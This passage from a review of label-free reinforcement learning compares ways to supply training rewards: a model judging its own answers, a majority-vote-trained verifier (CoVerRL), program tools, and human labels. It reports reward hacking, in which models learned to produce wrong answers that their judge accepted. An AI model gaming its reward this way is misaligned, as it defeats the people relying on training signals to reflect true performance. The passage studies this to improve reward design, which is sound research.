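He and colleagues describe the self-verification reward ambiguously. They write that the model judged its own solutions by answering "True" or "False", but also that they used the exact scoring function to compute rewards. The other results indicate that the training reward came from the model's judgement. If it had come from the exact scoring function, reward accuracy would have stayed at 100% and the wording of the judging prompt would not have mattered. Instead, reward accuracy fell around step 200, and the base model learned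 with only one of two prompts. The exact scoring function presumably supplied the reward in the comparison run and measured accuracy in the others.

After the drop, which He and colleagues attribute to the model trying to exploit the judge, reward accuracy recovered and stabilized above 0.5. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because a judge that approved every answer would have a reward accuracy of 0.6 whenever 60% of the answers were correct. The share of truly correct solutions also kept rising throughout training, which is better evidence because a judge that always gave the same verdict could not have caused it.

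No outside program corrected the model during training, although He and colleagues call this kind of reward "external". The model could judge its own answers usefully because the question includes the numbers and the target, so checking takes only simple arithmetic. The experiment does not show that the model could judge a competition solution equally well.

An earlier trial shows that whether such a judge works can depend on its prompt. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown with a fixed copy of the same model as the judge, and tried four judging prompts. With three of them, the model eventually found wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the reward no longer reflected true performance. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, training went about as well as with an exact checker. But the researchers needed the exact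 checker to find out which prompt was safe.

The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B was less sensitive to prompt wording in He and colleagues' experiment. It learned with both prompts, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to above 80%.

A judge can be useful even if it is no better than the model at solving the problems. Simonds and colleagues used GPT-4o, which scored 42% on a set of competition integrals, to judge a 7-billion-parameter model that started at 50%. After training, the smaller model scored 67%. The set has only 20 problems, so the gain is about three more correct answers, but it fits the idea that recognizing a correct integral is easier than finding one.

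### A verifier trained on the votes themselves

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier without any outside evidence. One model alternates between solving problems and judging solutions. The majority vote provides the labels for training it as a judge, and the judge then filters out popular answers that it marks as wrong. CoVerRL outperformed other label-free methods by 4.7% to 5.9% on mathematics benchmarks, and the model's accuracy at judging its own solutions rose from about 55% to over 85%.

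If the judge were right 85% of the time about both answers to the test question, weighting the votes by its approval would make the correct answer win by 12.8% to 6.8%. Any accuracy above 75% would be enough. But a judge that averages 85% over many questions may be less accurate on those where the majority is wrong, because the training labels there are reversed and the judge learns to approve the wrong answer and reject the correct one.

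CoVerRL can still correct some majorities if the judge applies what it learned on other questions. For example, the judge might learn to detect a dropped minus sign on problems where the majority is right, then reject a popular answer with the same error. If a misunderstanding affects every question of a certain type, the judge has no such examples to learn from. The tools in T3RL and the labels in CARE can contradict the model even then, if the translation or the label is correct.

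### Cost, coverage and the questions that remain

| Source of the signal | Main cost | Questions it covers | Remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels for some questions | A person's time for each label | Any question that someone can answer | Mistakes in the labels, and wrong votes kept for other questions |
| Programs written by a verifier | An extra response and a program run for each rollout | Questions whose answer a short program can compute | Wrong translations of the question |
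| An exact checker | Writing the checker, tests or formal statement | Tasks with a mechanical test of success | Untested cases and wrong formal statements |
| A model as judge | An extra response for each rollout | Tasks on which the model can recognize a correct answer | Wrong answers that the judge approves |

With 64 rollouts, T3RL used 61% more tokens than TTRL and took 26% longer. With 16 rollouts, T3RL used 60% fewer tokens than TTRL with 64 and scored higher on AIME 2024, at 20.0% against 15.8%. Liao and colleagues do not report TTRL with 16 rollouts in this comparison, so it is unclear how much accuracy TTRL would have lost with the same reduction. CARE's networks add little training time. Training the 4-billion-parameter model took 22.2 hours, compared with 20.5 hours for random selection without the remaining votes, so the main expense would be the labels.

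Many questions have answers that are hard to check. A graduate-level science question may depend on a fact that no calculation can confirm, so someone has to look it up or run an experiment. Checking the result of a long derivation may require repeating the derivation. A forecast can't be scored until the event happens, and essays and proofs in ordinary language have no exact test. For these, a true label from an expert is usually the only one of the four sources that doesn't rely on a model's judgement.

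Experts cannot label questions that nobody can answer yet, and such questions motivated Shafayat and colleagues to train without an answer key. Some of their answers can still be checked exactly. For example, if a mathematical conjecture has a correct formal statement, Lean can verify a proof that nobody knew in advance.
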